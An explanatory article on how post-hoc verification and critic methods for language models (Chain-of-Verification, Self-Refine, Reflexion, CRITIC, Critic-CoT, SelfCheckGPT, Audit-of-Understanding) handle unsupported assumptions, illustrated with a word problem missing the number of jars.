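# Checking a Language Model's Answer After It Is Written: When Verification and Critic Models Fail to Undo an Unsupported Assumption

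## What it means to check an answer after it is written

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that continues whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Their wrong answers read much like their right ones, so developers often add a checking stage. After the model writes a complete answer, called the draft, the same model, a different model or an ordinary program checks it. This is usually called post-hoc verification. Examples include a user asking a chatbot to look over its own answer, a second model looking for faults in a proof, and a test suite running generated code.

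How much the second stage can put right depends partly on how the draft came about.

### One token at a time

*Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model generates text, for readers who teach mathematics. Software first splits the user's text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next, and a sampling step picks one. The program adds that token to the end of the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a special end marker or reaches a length limit.

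A model's context is the text it can read at any step, including everything it has already written. The answer doesn't label which numbers the model copied from the question and which it made up, and both become input to the next step. An assumption in the opening line is therefore part of the input for every later line. The model can still write "wait, that isn't given" and change course, but the assumption remains in its context when it does.

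Strohmaier and colleagues point out that asking a model how it solved a problem only makes it generate more text. A model that reviews its own draft is also generating new text, usually with the draft in its context.

Many recent models write out long working before they answer, and some of that working is already checking. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, searched model outputs for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 models and 73% from the DeepSeek models, against 1–2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. "Draft" here means the first complete answer, including any checking done while producing it. Diffusion language models don't write strictly from left to right, but they seem to have a related problem. *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (2026) found that such a model can carry information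 about its own errors and still fail to fix them in place, because the surrounding text leads it to repeat the mistake. The paper's remedy was to have the model write the whole block again.

### A missing number of jars

Take this problem: Lani baked 55 cookies and divided them equally among her jars. How many cookies are in each jar?

The problem can't be answered because it doesn't give the number of jars. Suppose a model drafts this answer: "Lani has 5 jars. 55 ÷ 5 = 11. Each jar holds 11 cookies." If Lani actually has 11 jars, each jar holds 5 cookies and the draft is wrong.

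The example adapts one from *Pause or Fabricate?* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which includes a model's working on a similar problem. That model flagged the missing information within a few sentences, tried five jars and eleven cookies anyway, and finally answered that the information was insufficient. The draft above shows what the answer would have looked like if the model had kept the assumed five jars.

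"Lani has 5 jars" is an unsupported assumption, meaning a premise that the answer depends on but that is not given in the question, implied by it, or otherwise established. It differs from two more familiar kinds of error. If the draft had begun "Lani baked 50 cookies", it would contain a wrong fact, which anyone could catch by comparing it with the question. If it had continued "55 ÷ 5 = 12", it would contain a wrong step, which a calculator would catch without the question. The assumption about the jars contradicts nothing, the division is correct, and the conclusion follows. A checker who asks only whether each line is false will therefore miss the assumption, and has to ask where the 5 came from to find it.

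*Audit-of-Understanding* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues, 2025) sorts the premises of an answer into given, inferred and missing. The 55 cookies are given, the claim that each jar holds 55 divided by the number of jars is inferred, and the number of jars is missing. A missing premise can still be true. If Lani happens to own five jars, the draft is right by luck but still unsupported.

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, built 274 problems with a premise removed or damaged. In the original version of one problem, a ten-question contest awarded 5 points for a right answer and took off 2 for a wrong one. Olivia answered every question and scored 29, so she got 7 right. The altered version omits the point values, and a model's response invented them and returned a number. Nearly any number of right answers is possible, depending on the values chosen. If a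 right answer earned 12 points and a wrong one lost 1, Olivia got 3 right. If the values were 4 and 7, she got 9 right.

Tong and colleagues score a response 0 if it makes up the missing information without saying so, 25 if it states the assumption but answers anyway, 50 if it declines to answer, 75 if it leaves the unknown as a variable (here, 55 divided by the number of jars), and 100 if it asks for the missing information. GPT-5, a 2025 model, had the highest average of the nine models they list, at 20.

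Whether a model refuses an unanswerable problem depends a good deal on how obvious the gap is. A classic test from mathematics education describes a ship carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats and asks for the captain's age. In the original 1980 study, 78% of first- and second-graders computed one. Strohmaier and colleagues found that the unanswerable problems models refused were mostly blatant cases like this one. OpenAI's o3 still worked out an answer to 29% of the unanswerable problems as if nothing were wrong. Instructions to ask for missing information help, but not enough. In *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, a 2025 evaluation of reasoning models, the models asked about 25% of the time without such instructions and about 50% of the time with them.

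A model can also flag missing information in a problem, then fail to flag it once the prompt supplies a made-up value. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) gave a model a word problem with no prices in it and asked for a total in dollars. When the prompt added "given that Jones was born in Ohio", the model replied that the problem contained no financial information. When it instead added "given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered 42, without commenting on the invented price. Accepting a premise that the user supplies is reasonable, as Madiraju grants, so the second answer isn't a failed check. But the result raises doubts about any method that relies on a model to detect, afterwards, that the 5 in "5 jars" had no source.

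A model's confidence in its answer also reveals little about whether the question rests on a false presupposition. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested this with five models on 1,000 real questions from Reddit, half of which had a false presupposition. Using the models' confidence to separate the two halves gave scores from 0.49 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance.

### Who checks, what the checker sees, and what follows an objection

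Methods for checking a draft go by many names, but three choices define any of them.

Checks differ in who or what does the checking, which may be the model that wrote the draft, another model, or a tool such as a calculator, search engine or code interpreter. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, separates same-model from cross-model correction, and both from checks that use outside information, meaning evidence the model did not produce. Lu and colleagues further divide cross-model checkers into those from the writer's own model family and those from other families, because they suspect that related models share blind spots. In the cookie problem, the check needs outside information about the missing fact, such as a photograph of Lani's shelf or a reply from Lani. A calculator would only confirm that 55 ÷ 5 is 11, and the draft would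 pass.

Checkers also differ in what they see. Most commonly, the checker reads the question and the whole draft, so it reads "Lani has 5 jars" before it has worked anything out itself. *Verification Mirage*, a 2026 study of medical image questions, warns that checking can then become answering nearly the same question again with a plausible answer in view. A designer can show the checker less. In Chain-of-Verification, the model answers short questions about its draft separately, to reduce the influence of the draft's wording. A designer can also narrow the task. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) have one component propose possible errors and another judge each proposal, because confirming a specific error is easier than finding one.

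The last choice is what happens when the checker objects, and it probably gets less attention than it deserves.

A filter withholds the answer. Lani's question goes unanswered, or goes to a person, but nobody reads "11".

In a repair, the model gets its draft back to revise, usually with the objection attached. The draft, including "5 jars", stays in the context. Qiu and colleagues show how badly a repair can fail when the model is small and the objection is uninformative. In their problem, a bunch of paper has 4 sheets, a bundle has 2 and a heap has 20. Barbara removed 114 sheets, and the model has to find x, but the sentence explaining what x counts is missing. The model assumed x of each, wrote 4x + 2x + 20x = 114, and gave x = 5, which doesn't solve that equation. It was told three times that it was wrong and should try again, and each time it wrote the same equation and the same answer.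 When the missing sentence is restored, x is 3.

A restart throws the draft away and begins again from the question alone. This removes "5 jars" from the context but not whatever led the model to write it, so the new draft may well contain 5 jars again, or 6. *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) compares restart with repair on programming tasks where the first attempt failed a test.

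Correcting an answer and refusing to give one have different trade-offs, which a single accuracy figure can hide. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a successful correction preserves information while a well-placed refusal avoids an unsupported commitment, and that both can raise measured accuracy, but over different denominators. For example, a filter that withholds the answer to every hard question will look very accurate because only the remaining answers are counted.

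### Two ways for a checker to be wrong

A false acceptance occurs when the checker passes a wrong answer. In the example, the checker reads "Each jar holds 11 cookies", confirms the division and approves the answer.

A false rejection occurs when the checker rejects a correct answer. Suppose the model had correctly written, "The number of jars is missing, so there is no single answer; with n jars it is 55/n." A checker that accepts only a number may reject this, and a repair step may then add the invented figure that the draft had left out.

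The two rates, together with how often the drafts are right to begin with, determine what a check is worth. Let p be the share of drafts that are right, a the rate of false acceptance among wrong drafts and r the rate of false rejection among right ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

$$\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r)+(1-p)a}$$

Suppose 60 of 100 drafts are right, and the checker passes half of the wrong ones and fails a tenth of the right ones. It accepts 54 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so 73% of accepted answers are right, up from 60%. Lu and colleagues call this increase the verifier gain and show that it predicts how much a system improves if it keeps restarting until the checker accepts an answer. Nie and colleagues use the reciprocal of the fraction of accepted answers that are right, which is the number of accepted answers a human expert must read for each right one.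 If only one draft in ten is right, and the checker passes 20% of the wrong drafts and fails 5% of the right ones, the expert reads about 2.9 answers per right one instead of 10.

The restart calculation holds only if the model has some chance of answering each problem correctly, and an unsupported assumption can remove that chance. If the model fills in the missing number of jars in every draft, every draft is wrong, and more attempts only give a lenient checker more chances to accept one.

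Madiraju inserted a made-up supporting fact into worked solutions and asked four models whether the answer followed. The largest model flagged 29% of these solutions, and the other three flagged between 1% and 21%. The wording of the question matters because an answer can follow from an invented fact. Whether the answer follows is therefore the wrong question to ask about Lani's jars, but it is close to what many checkers are meant to judge. *Verification Mirage* describes wrong answers that pass a check once and then persist through later rounds of correction.

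### The disputed claim

When a model makes an unsupported assumption while drafting an answer, that assumption shapes what the model writes next. A check that starts after the draft is complete is therefore too late to remove that influence.

Abdaljalil and colleagues write more cautiously that, with post-hoc methods, "unsupported assumptions may already have influenced predictions". They offer this as a reason for auditing premises before the model answers, but they don't test it. Their experiments compare the audit with other ways of prompting a model to reason, none of which checks a finished draft. The cautious claim is close to a restatement of how token-by-token generation works. The stronger claim, that the influence survives the check, depends on what the checker detects and what the system does next. It could easily be true when the system tries to repair a flawed answer but not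 when it filters the answer out.

The evidence on whether a later check can undo an unsupported assumption includes a formal argument about conditioning an answer on premises, as well as several kinds of experiments. In some, researchers put a wrong draft in the context or withdraw a premise after the model has used it. In others, they change whose draft the checker reads and how much of it. Researchers have also measured accuracy before and after self-correction, with and without outside information, and have trained models specifically to check answers. Some of these models are now in use. In a last group of experiments, researchers run the check before the answer is written or check the assumptions themselves.

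## How Chain-of-Verification, critic prompting and self-evaluation work

Abdaljalil and colleagues warn that a check may come after an unsupported assumption has already shaped the answer, and they give Chain-of-Verification and "Critic-Prompting" as examples. They also group Chain-of-Verification with SelfCheckGPT and Reflexion as self-evaluation. Most of these methods date from 2023, and their published scores come from models far weaker than current ones, but researchers still run the same designs on newer models. The designs differ a good deal in what the checker reads and what happens to the draft afterwards.

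### Four steps with one model

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) use one model for every step of the method in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. The model drafts an answer. It then uses the question and the draft to write short questions that would test the draft's factual claims. It answers those questions and writes a revised answer. Each prompt includes a few worked examples of its step. The method uses no search engine or database, so any improvement has to come from information already in the model.

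In the paper's main example, a user asks for politicians born in New York. The model's draft lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump, Michael Bloomberg and others. The model then writes questions such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" and answers Chicago for Clinton, Queens, New York for Trump, and Boston for Bloomberg. The revised list leaves out Clinton and Bloomberg, keeps Trump, and includes Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

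The model had put Clinton on the list even though it could state Clinton's birthplace correctly. Clinton and Bloomberg both have strong ties to New York, which probably explains the mistake. Dhuliawala and colleagues found the same pattern across a set of similar questions. Only about 17% of the names in the drafts belonged there, but the model answered about 70% of the separate questions about such names correctly. These percentages measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show how much the answers improved. But it suggests that the model could fix many of these errors without outside information, because a short, direct question brought out a fact that the long answer had got wrong.

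Lani's jars are a harder case. No way of asking will bring out the number of jars, because the model never had it.

### What each prompt contains

The paper tests four versions of the method, which differ mainly in how much the model can read while it checks its own claims.

In the joint version, one prompt covers both the questions and the answers. The model writes a question and answers it before writing the next, with the draft still in its context. Dhuliawala and colleagues suspected that the model would just copy its answers from the draft.

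The two-step version splits this work. The first prompt contains the draft and produces the questions. The second contains the questions without the draft.

The factored version gives every question its own prompt, so the model can't copy from the draft or from its other answers.

Factor-and-revise adds an explicit comparison. For each question, another prompt shows the model the original claim next to the question and its answer, and the model labels the claim consistent, inconsistent or partially consistent. In the paper's example, a draft places a war after the 1845 US annexation of Texas, the model asks when Texas seceded from Mexico, and the answer is 1836. Both dates are correct because they refer to different events, so flagging the claim as inconsistent, as the paper says the comparison should, would be a false rejection.

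In the factored version, the model answers the verification questions without seeing the draft, but it still reads the draft when it writes them, so a question can repeat a claim from the draft. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested the factored version on one set of lists and found that 22% of the listed items were right with open questions and 19% with yes/no questions. Their screenshots of ChatGPT show how a yes/no question can get a wrong answer. When they asked for the birth date of the Japanese politician Fumio Kishida, ChatGPT gave 29 July 1957, but when they asked whether it was 27 July 1957, ChatGPT said yes. It also agreed that John F. Kennedy Jr. was born in Boston, and in the same reply placed the birth at a hospital in Washington.

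### Results on Llama 65B

Dhuliawala and colleagues ran these versions on Llama 65B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. In the table below, precision is the share of listed items that are correct. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of all correct answers that the model gave. FactScore is the percentage of facts in a biography that an automatic fact-checker found support for in retrieved documents.

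| Task and measure | Draft | Joint | Two-step | Factored | Factor-and-revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists from Wikidata, precision | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.32 | – |
| Lists from Wikipedia categories, precision | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.22 | – |
| Questions with several answers, F1 | 0.39 | 0.46 | – | 0.48 | – |
| Biographies, FactScore | 55.9 | 60.8 | – | 63.7 | 71.4 |
| Facts per biography | 16.6 | 12.8 | – | 11.7 | 12.3 |

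On the Wikidata lists, which ask for people of a given profession born in a given city, precision more than doubled, mostly because names were deleted. The average draft had 2.95 wrong names and 0.59 right ones. After the two-step version, 0.68 wrong names and 0.38 right ones remained. More than a third of the right names were lost, which Dhuliawala and colleagues call relatively small. Nearly two-thirds of the remaining names were still wrong, because so few of the original names were right.

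The results were better for biographies. Multiplying FactScore by the number of facts gives a rough count of 9.3 supported and 7.3 unsupported facts in the average draft. After factor-and-revise the counts are about 8.8 and 3.5, so the method removed about half of the unsupported facts and few of the supported ones. On the questions with several answers, the factored version raised recall from 0.38 to 0.46, so it must have added right answers as well as removing wrong ones.

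Comparing the joint and two-step versions tests the disputed claim most directly, since they differ mainly in whether the model can read the draft while answering the verification questions. Hiding the draft helped on every task in the table, and raised precision from 0.29 to 0.36 on one set of list questions and from 0.15 to 0.21 on the other. Also splitting up the questions, as the factored version does, made little further difference. The factored version scored 0.32 on the first set, but each set has only 55 or 56 questions, so the drop from 0.36 may be noise.

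Dhuliawala and colleagues say this is because models that read their own false statements tend to repeat them. They had already seen the problem that critics now raise against Chain-of-Verification, and had built two versions of the method to reduce it. Later trials test the same idea more directly by hiding the draft from the checker.

The same table also counts against the strongest form of the claim. On the Wikidata lists, the joint version gained 0.12 even though it could see the draft, compared with 0.19 for the best version, so seeing the draft weakened the check but didn't disable it. On the biographies, hiding the draft added 2.9 points and the explicit comparison added another 7.7. How the system used the answers seems to have mattered more there than whether the model could see the draft while producing them.

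### The last step reads the draft again

In the factored version of Chain-of-Verification, the final prompt contains a passage from the draft, then the words "From another source", then the questions and answers. The model has to write a passage consistent with both. The same model wrote the draft, the questions and the answers, so there is no other source. The wording may be meant to make the model give the answers more weight.

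The final step therefore repairs the draft, so Hillary Clinton's name is in the context again when the model writes the new list. The paper describes this step in two ways for factor-and-revise. The method section keeps the draft in the final prompt and adds the verdicts, while the appendix describes splicing the consistent facts together. Splicing would filter out each claim the model had labelled inconsistent, which might account for some of the 7.7 points. None of the versions produces the final answer from the question and the checks alone, so the results can't show how much rereading the draft at this stage hurts the answer.

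Dhuliawala and colleagues also say that they tested only directly stated factual errors. They mention that hallucinations can take the form of incorrect reasoning steps too, but they did not test those.

In the cookie problem, a model given the draft "Lani has 5 jars. 55 ÷ 5 = 11" may well generate the question "What is 55 divided by 5?" The answer, 11, would confirm the draft. A better question is how many jars Lani has, but in the factored version the model would see only that question, without the cookie problem. The right reply is that there isn't enough information to tell. But the example questions in the prompt all get answers, so the model may produce another number, and the final prompt would present that number as coming from another source.

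Chain-of-Verification has done less well in newer tests that go beyond listing simple facts. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, rebuilt it with Llama, Qwen and Mistral models and tested it on programming problems and story writing. The programs and stories became more varied, but the models were about as good as before at writing correct programs that obeyed the given constraints. In chemistry, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, found that it did not solve the problem for any kind of claim they tested.

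### Giving the writer its own criticism

Chain-of-Verification turns the draft into questions that check its claims. A simpler approach is to ask the model what is wrong with its draft and then ask for a revision.

In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), the same model writes a draft, writes feedback on it, and rewrites it using the feedback. The model repeats the last two steps until the feedback indicates that the answer is good enough, or for at most four rounds. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) classifies the method as a way to improve answers by using more computation when answering.

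Self-Refine never discards a draft. If x is the task, y₀ the first draft and fb₀ the feedback on it, the next version is

$$y_{t+1} = \mathcal{M}\left(p_{\text{refine}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, fb_0 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, fb_t\right)$$

where M is the model, p is the instruction with its examples, and the double bars mean that the texts follow one another in the prompt. By the third revision the model is reading three drafts and three sets of comments. Madaan and colleagues argue that this history lets the model learn from past mistakes and avoid repeating them. Dhuliawala and colleagues, in the same year, thought that rereading a mistake makes a model more likely to repeat it.

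Both could be right for the tasks they used. Self-Refine did best where the draft was acceptable but could be improved. For example, in a dialogue task, judges preferred GPT-4's refined replies to its originals 74.6% of the time. Self-Refine barely changed accuracy on school-level maths. GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1% correct, ChatGPT went from 74.8% to 75.0%, and GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%.

The maths result is weak evidence about whether rereading a draft does harm, because the process rarely reached a real revision. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. About a quarter of its answers were wrong, so even if it had objected only to wrong answers, it would have passed at least three-quarters of them. Madaan and colleagues attribute this to chains of reasoning that look consistent, which can mislead a model into seeing no error. The draft about Lani's jars is reasoning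 of this kind.

### Trying again with notes

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) has the model try again after a failed attempt, with a written lesson from the last one. An evaluator decides whether each attempt succeeded. If it failed, the model reads the attempt and writes a short reflection on what went wrong, which is stored in a memory that holds up to three reflections. The process repeats until the evaluator passes an attempt or the model runs out of attempts.

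In one test, the model must examine a mug under a desk lamp in a simulated household described in text. It picks up a mug, fails to use the lamp, and gives up. It then writes a reflection saying that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should go there first. The researchers reset the household, and the model succeeds on its second attempt.

This is close to a restart, but the model writes the reflection after reading the failed attempt, so a false belief can survive in it. In the programming tests, the method is a repair, because the model receives its previous code, the test results and the reflection together. On a set of trivia questions, Shinn and colleagues found that adding a reflection gave a score 8 points higher than showing the model only its most recent attempt.

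The evaluator matters at least as much as the notes. For the trivia questions, it compared each answer with the correct one, so the model learned whether it had been right, which a real user usually can't tell it. For programming, the model wrote up to six tests of its own per problem. The process stops when a program passes these tests, so a wrong program that passes is never corrected. On the Python benchmark HumanEval, only 1.4% of the programs that passed were wrong, and accuracy rose from 80% to 91%. On MBPP, another Python benchmark, 16.3% were wrong, and accuracy fell from 80% to 77%. The model's own tests seem especially weak against an unsupported assumption, since a model that has misread the task can build the same misreading into the tests.

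### Criticism backed by a tool

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) keeps the cycle of criticism and revision but lets the model consult a tool before it criticises. The model reads the task, its draft and the prompt "What's the problem with the above answer?" For factual questions, it can search Google and read an excerpt from the top page. For maths, it writes a program, and a Python interpreter returns the result or an error message. For toxic text, an outside service scores the draft. The model then writes a new answer with the task, the latest draft and the critique in its context.

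Across three sets of factual questions, ChatGPT's F1 score rose by an average of 7.7 points when it used Google search and by 2.3 points when it had to generate the evidence itself.

An interpreter is less useful against a made-up premise, because it catches a missing number only if the model hasn't already filled it in. One of the error messages in the paper is "num_pizza is not defined". A program that divides 55 by the number of jars without setting that number would crash in the same way, which would expose the gap. But if the program begins with "jars = 5", it runs and prints 11.

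In principle, the cycle ends when the critique finds nothing wrong. In the experiments on questions and maths, it also ended when the answer stayed the same through two corrections in a row, or after three or four rounds. Stopping because the answer hasn't changed can leave a wrong answer in place. This would have happened with the model in Qiu and colleagues' test that kept returning x = 5 for Barbara's sheets of paper.

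Gou and colleagues also compared revision with new attempts. The system was told which drafts were wrong and revised only those. The alternative was to write several new answers and keep the one that best matched the correct answer. Revision scored higher by an average of 4.5 points with one model and 3.3 with the other, although new attempts did slightly better for ChatGPT on one of the three question sets. Only the revisions could draw on search results, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the old draft. It does suggest that good evidence can more than make up for any harm the draft does.

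### A trained critic

In *Critic-CoT*, Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2024) train the model to criticise instead of giving it a tool to use when it answers. The critic judges the chain of thought (CoT), the written-out steps of a solution, one step at a time.

The training examples come from maths problems with known answers. A model attempts a problem, and a critic, at first GPT-4 Turbo, labels each step right or wrong. If the attempt reached the known answer, the researchers keep the critique only when it found no error. If the attempt was wrong, they keep the critique only when it flagged a step and a rewrite from that step onwards reached the known answer. They train Llama-3-70B on the critiques and rewrites they kept.

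This procedure avoids the cost of paying people to label the steps, but it counts a solution as correct even if the solution invents a premise and happens to reach the known answer. It then discards critiques that object to the premise. The training problems also all have definite answers, so the model gets little practice at flagging problems that can't be solved.

The trained critic can work in two ways. In the first, the model rewrites its solution starting from the first step that the critic flagged, and the critic checks the result again. After eight failed revisions, the process goes back to the original solution and tries again, up to eight times. Each restart still revises the original solution instead of writing a new one from scratch. If the critic flags "Lani has 5 jars", which comes first, the rewrite replaces that step and everything that followed from it, but if the critic flags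 only a later step, the solution still assumes five jars.

In the second, the critic acts as a filter. The model writes 96 or 512 solutions, the critic discards those in which it finds an error, and the most common remaining answer becomes the final one. On 500 competition problems, revision raised the trained model's accuracy from 57.6% to 57.8%, while filtering 512 solutions raised the accuracy of the vote from 65.4% to 68.4%. Revision helped more on easier school problems, raising accuracy from 91.7% to 93.3%. Zheng and colleagues also trained a version on rewrites without critiques, and its accuracy on the school problems fell from 92.0% to 88.2% when it revised its own work.

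### Comparing the draft with fresh samples

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) gives the model the original request 20 more times, with the randomness turned up, and checks whether the new answers agree with the first. It never asks the model to criticise its draft. A fact the model has learned should recur across the answers, while invented details should vary.

In the best-performing version, a model reads one of the new answers and one sentence from the draft, and decides whether the answer supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1, and anything else as 0.5. The average over the 20 answers is the sentence's score:

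$$S(i) = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{n=1}^{20} x_i^n$$

A score near 1 suggests an invented claim. The method does not revise the sentence, so the user has to decide what to do with it.

Manakul and colleagues tried this on 238 short encyclopedia articles by GPT-3, in which people had marked 73% of the sentences as wholly or partly inaccurate. The scores for whole articles correlated well with the human judgements (0.78). Using a real Wikipedia paragraph in place of the 20 samples raised the correlation to 0.86.

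The model writes the new answers without seeing the draft, so the draft can't influence them. However, the new answers can all make the same assumption as the draft. If the 20 new solutions variously give Lani 3, 5, 8 and 10 jars, the sentence "Lani has 5 jars" gets a high score, which marks it as suspicious. If nearly all of them give her 5, perhaps because 55 is divisible by 5, the sentence passes.

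### What "critic prompting" covers

The table sets the methods side by side. "Writer" here means the model when it produces the next answer.

| Method | What the checker reads | What it produces | What the writer reads next | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Verification, factored | One short question at a time, without the draft | Answers to the questions | The draft, the questions and the answers | After one revision |
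| Self-Refine | The task and the latest draft | Written feedback | The task, every draft and all the feedback | When the feedback signals success, or after four rounds |
| Reflexion | The latest attempt and a sign of success or failure | A verdict and a written lesson | The task and up to three lessons; for programming, also the old code and test results | When the evaluator passes an attempt, or at a limit on attempts |
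| CRITIC | The task, the latest draft and the tool's output | A written critique | The task, the latest draft and the critique | When the critique finds no fault, the answer stops changing, the toxicity score is low enough, or the rounds run out |
| Critic-CoT, revising | The problem and the solution, step by step | A verdict on each step, with reasons | The problem, the solution and the critique of the flagged step | When the critic flags no step, or at the retry limit |
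| Critic-CoT, filtering | The problem and each of many solutions | A verdict on each step, with reasons | Nothing | After a vote among the solutions that pass |
| SelfCheckGPT | One sentence of the draft and one fresh answer at a time | A score for each sentence | Nothing | After 20 comparisons per sentence |

Abdaljalil and colleagues cite two papers for "Critic-Prompting", apparently CRITIC and Critic-CoT, but the two methods have little in common besides the word "critic". CRITIC gives outside information to a critic that has not been trained for the task. Critic-CoT uses no outside information and trains its critic, which makes "prompting" an odd name for it. Self-Refine fits the name better than either because it relies on prompts alone.

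The objection that a draft's influence survives the check applies to Self-Refine, to CRITIC and to Critic-CoT when it revises, because the model rewrites the answer with the old draft in its context. It doesn't apply to Critic-CoT as a filter, where no model rewrites anything. The filter either discards a solution that assumes Lani has five jars or passes it to the vote unchanged, and the outcome depends on whether the critic flags that assumption and how many of the other solutions share it.

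## Theory: the argument that a later check comes too late

Abdaljalil and colleagues try to keep unsupported assumptions out of an answer with a method called Audit-of-Understanding, in which the model lists the premises it would need and checks them before solving the problem. They also describe the method mathematically and prove results that show how much an early check guarantees.

### The audit as a rule for choosing an answer

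Given a question Q, the model first lists candidate premises G₁ to Gₘ, under instructions not to solve anything yet. For the cookie problem, the premises might be that Lani baked 55 cookies (G₁), that she divided them equally among her jars (G₂), and that she has a particular number of jars (G₃).

A validator then scores each premise 1 if the question states or implies it and 0 if not. In practice the validator is the same model with a different prompt. The premises that score 1 form the validated set, G⁺, and the rest form G⁻. Here G⁺ contains the premises about the cookies and the equal division, and G⁻ contains the premise about the number of jars.

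The last step picks the answer with the lowest expected loss, given the question and the validated set:

$$\hat a(Q) \in \arg\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}\left[L(a, A^*) \mid Q, G^+\right]$$

L(a, A*) is the loss, from 0 to 1, for answering a when the right answer is A*. If the loss is 1 for every wrong answer and 0 for the right one, the rule amounts to giving the most probable answer.

### What a perfect validator guarantees

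The main theorem concerns what the paper calls the reasoning trace. This isn't the working that a model writes out. It is the set of premises the answer depends on, in the sense that changing one of them could change the answer. If the validator never makes a mistake, the trace contains only validated premises:

$$\mathcal{T}(\hat a(Q)) \subseteq G^+$$

The paper defines a hallucination as an answer whose trace includes an unvalidated premise, so the probability of a hallucination is zero with a perfect validator.

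The proof takes only a few lines. The rule receives only Q and G⁺, so its output can't vary with anything in G⁻. This is correct, but it follows directly from the rule's definition, and even a rule that answered 7 to every question would satisfy the theorem.

The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because the rule still needs some way of dealing with missing premises. The paper has it average over them:

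$$P(y \mid Q, G^+) = \sum_{g} P(y \mid Q, G^+, g)\, P(g \mid Q, G^+)$$

Here y is a possible answer, g runs over the possible values of the unvalidated premises, and the last factor is the model's own estimate of how likely each value is. Suppose the model gives 5 jars a probability of 60% and 11 jars a probability of 40%. Then "11 cookies" gets 60%, "5 cookies" gets 40%, and the rule picks 11 cookies. The draft that assumed 5 jars gave the same answer. Yet the rule's answer counts as free of hallucination, because the rule would pick 11 cookies however many jars Lani really has.

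Abdaljalil and colleagues acknowledge that correctness depends on the probabilities used in this step. They suggest choosing cautious ones or letting the model decline to answer. If declining carries a penalty of λ, the rule declines whenever the most probable answer has a probability of 1 − λ or less. With λ at 0.3, the cutoff is 70% and the model declines the cookie problem. If it had been 90% sure of five jars, it would have answered 11. So the safeguard works only if the model is unsure about what it makes up. That is doubtful, since *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* found that models' confidence was nearly useless for identifying questions with a false presupposition.

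Another difficulty, which the paper doesn't raise, is that its rule and ordinary prompting would give the same answer for a reasoner with consistent probabilities. In the paper's notation, ordinary prompting averages over all the premises, while the rule conditions on a validated premise. But a premise passes validation only if the question states or implies it, so such a reasoner would already be certain of it after reading the question, and conditioning on it again would change nothing. Language models aren't consistent in this way, and making one write out its premises may well improve its answers, but the formula doesn't imply this, so it would have to be shown by experiment.

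### When the validator makes mistakes

A second result covers validators that make mistakes. Let R be the average loss, â_π the answer with an imperfect validator and a† the answer with a perfect one. In slightly simplified notation, the bound is

$$R(\hat a_\pi) - R(a^\dagger) \;\le\; \sum_i \beta_i\, u_i\, q_i \;+\; \sum_i \alpha_i\, p_i\, \Delta_i$$

The first sum covers unsupported premises that the validator passes. For premise i, uᵢ is the chance that it is unsupported, βᵢ is the chance that the validator passes it if it is unsupported, and qᵢ is the chance that the answer then uses it. The second sum covers supported premises that the validator rejects. Here αᵢ is the chance that the validator rejects premise i if it is supported, pᵢ is how often the answer would have used it, and Δᵢ is the most that removing it can add to the loss.

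Suppose a list contains one doubtful premise, which is unsupported in half of all questions, and four sound premises that every answer needs. When the doubtful premise is unsupported, the validator passes it 20% of the time, and the model then uses it 90% of the time. This contributes 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. The validator wrongly rejects each sound premise 5% of the time, with a loss of up to 0.6, which contributes up to 4 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.12. In this example the rejected sound premises can matter more than the unsupported one. The paper's audit prompt includes the instruction to be "strict and conservative", which should shrink the first sum and enlarge the second.

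The bound can't show that an early check beats a late one, because it compares an imperfect audit only with a perfect audit. Even the perfect audit could answer 11 in the cookie problem. The bound also covers only the listed premises, so if the model never lists the number of jars, the validator can't reject that premise. The bound's two error terms correspond to false acceptance and false rejection, so an audit before the answer can make the same two kinds of mistake as a check after it.

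### The rejected premise stays in the prompt

The theorem describes a rule that never receives the rejected premises, but the prompt that implements the rule includes them. The prompt contains the question and every premise, labelled SUPPORTED or MISSING, and instructs the model to use only the supported ones. If something critical is missing, the model is instructed to give a conditional answer or explain why an exact one isn't possible.

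How much this matters probably depends on the wording of the list. An entry such as "Lani has 5 jars: MISSING" puts the 5 in the context next to an objection to it, which is roughly what a model reads when it repairs a draft, whereas "The number of jars: MISSING" supplies no number. The influence of the 5 is likely to be weaker here than in a repair, because the model hasn't yet used it in any working. But the paper objects to post-hoc methods because an assumption may already have had an influence, and that could also happen with its own method. The accuracy gains it reports on school maths came from prompts like this one, so they aren't evidence for the theorem.

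### How an assumption reaches the final answer

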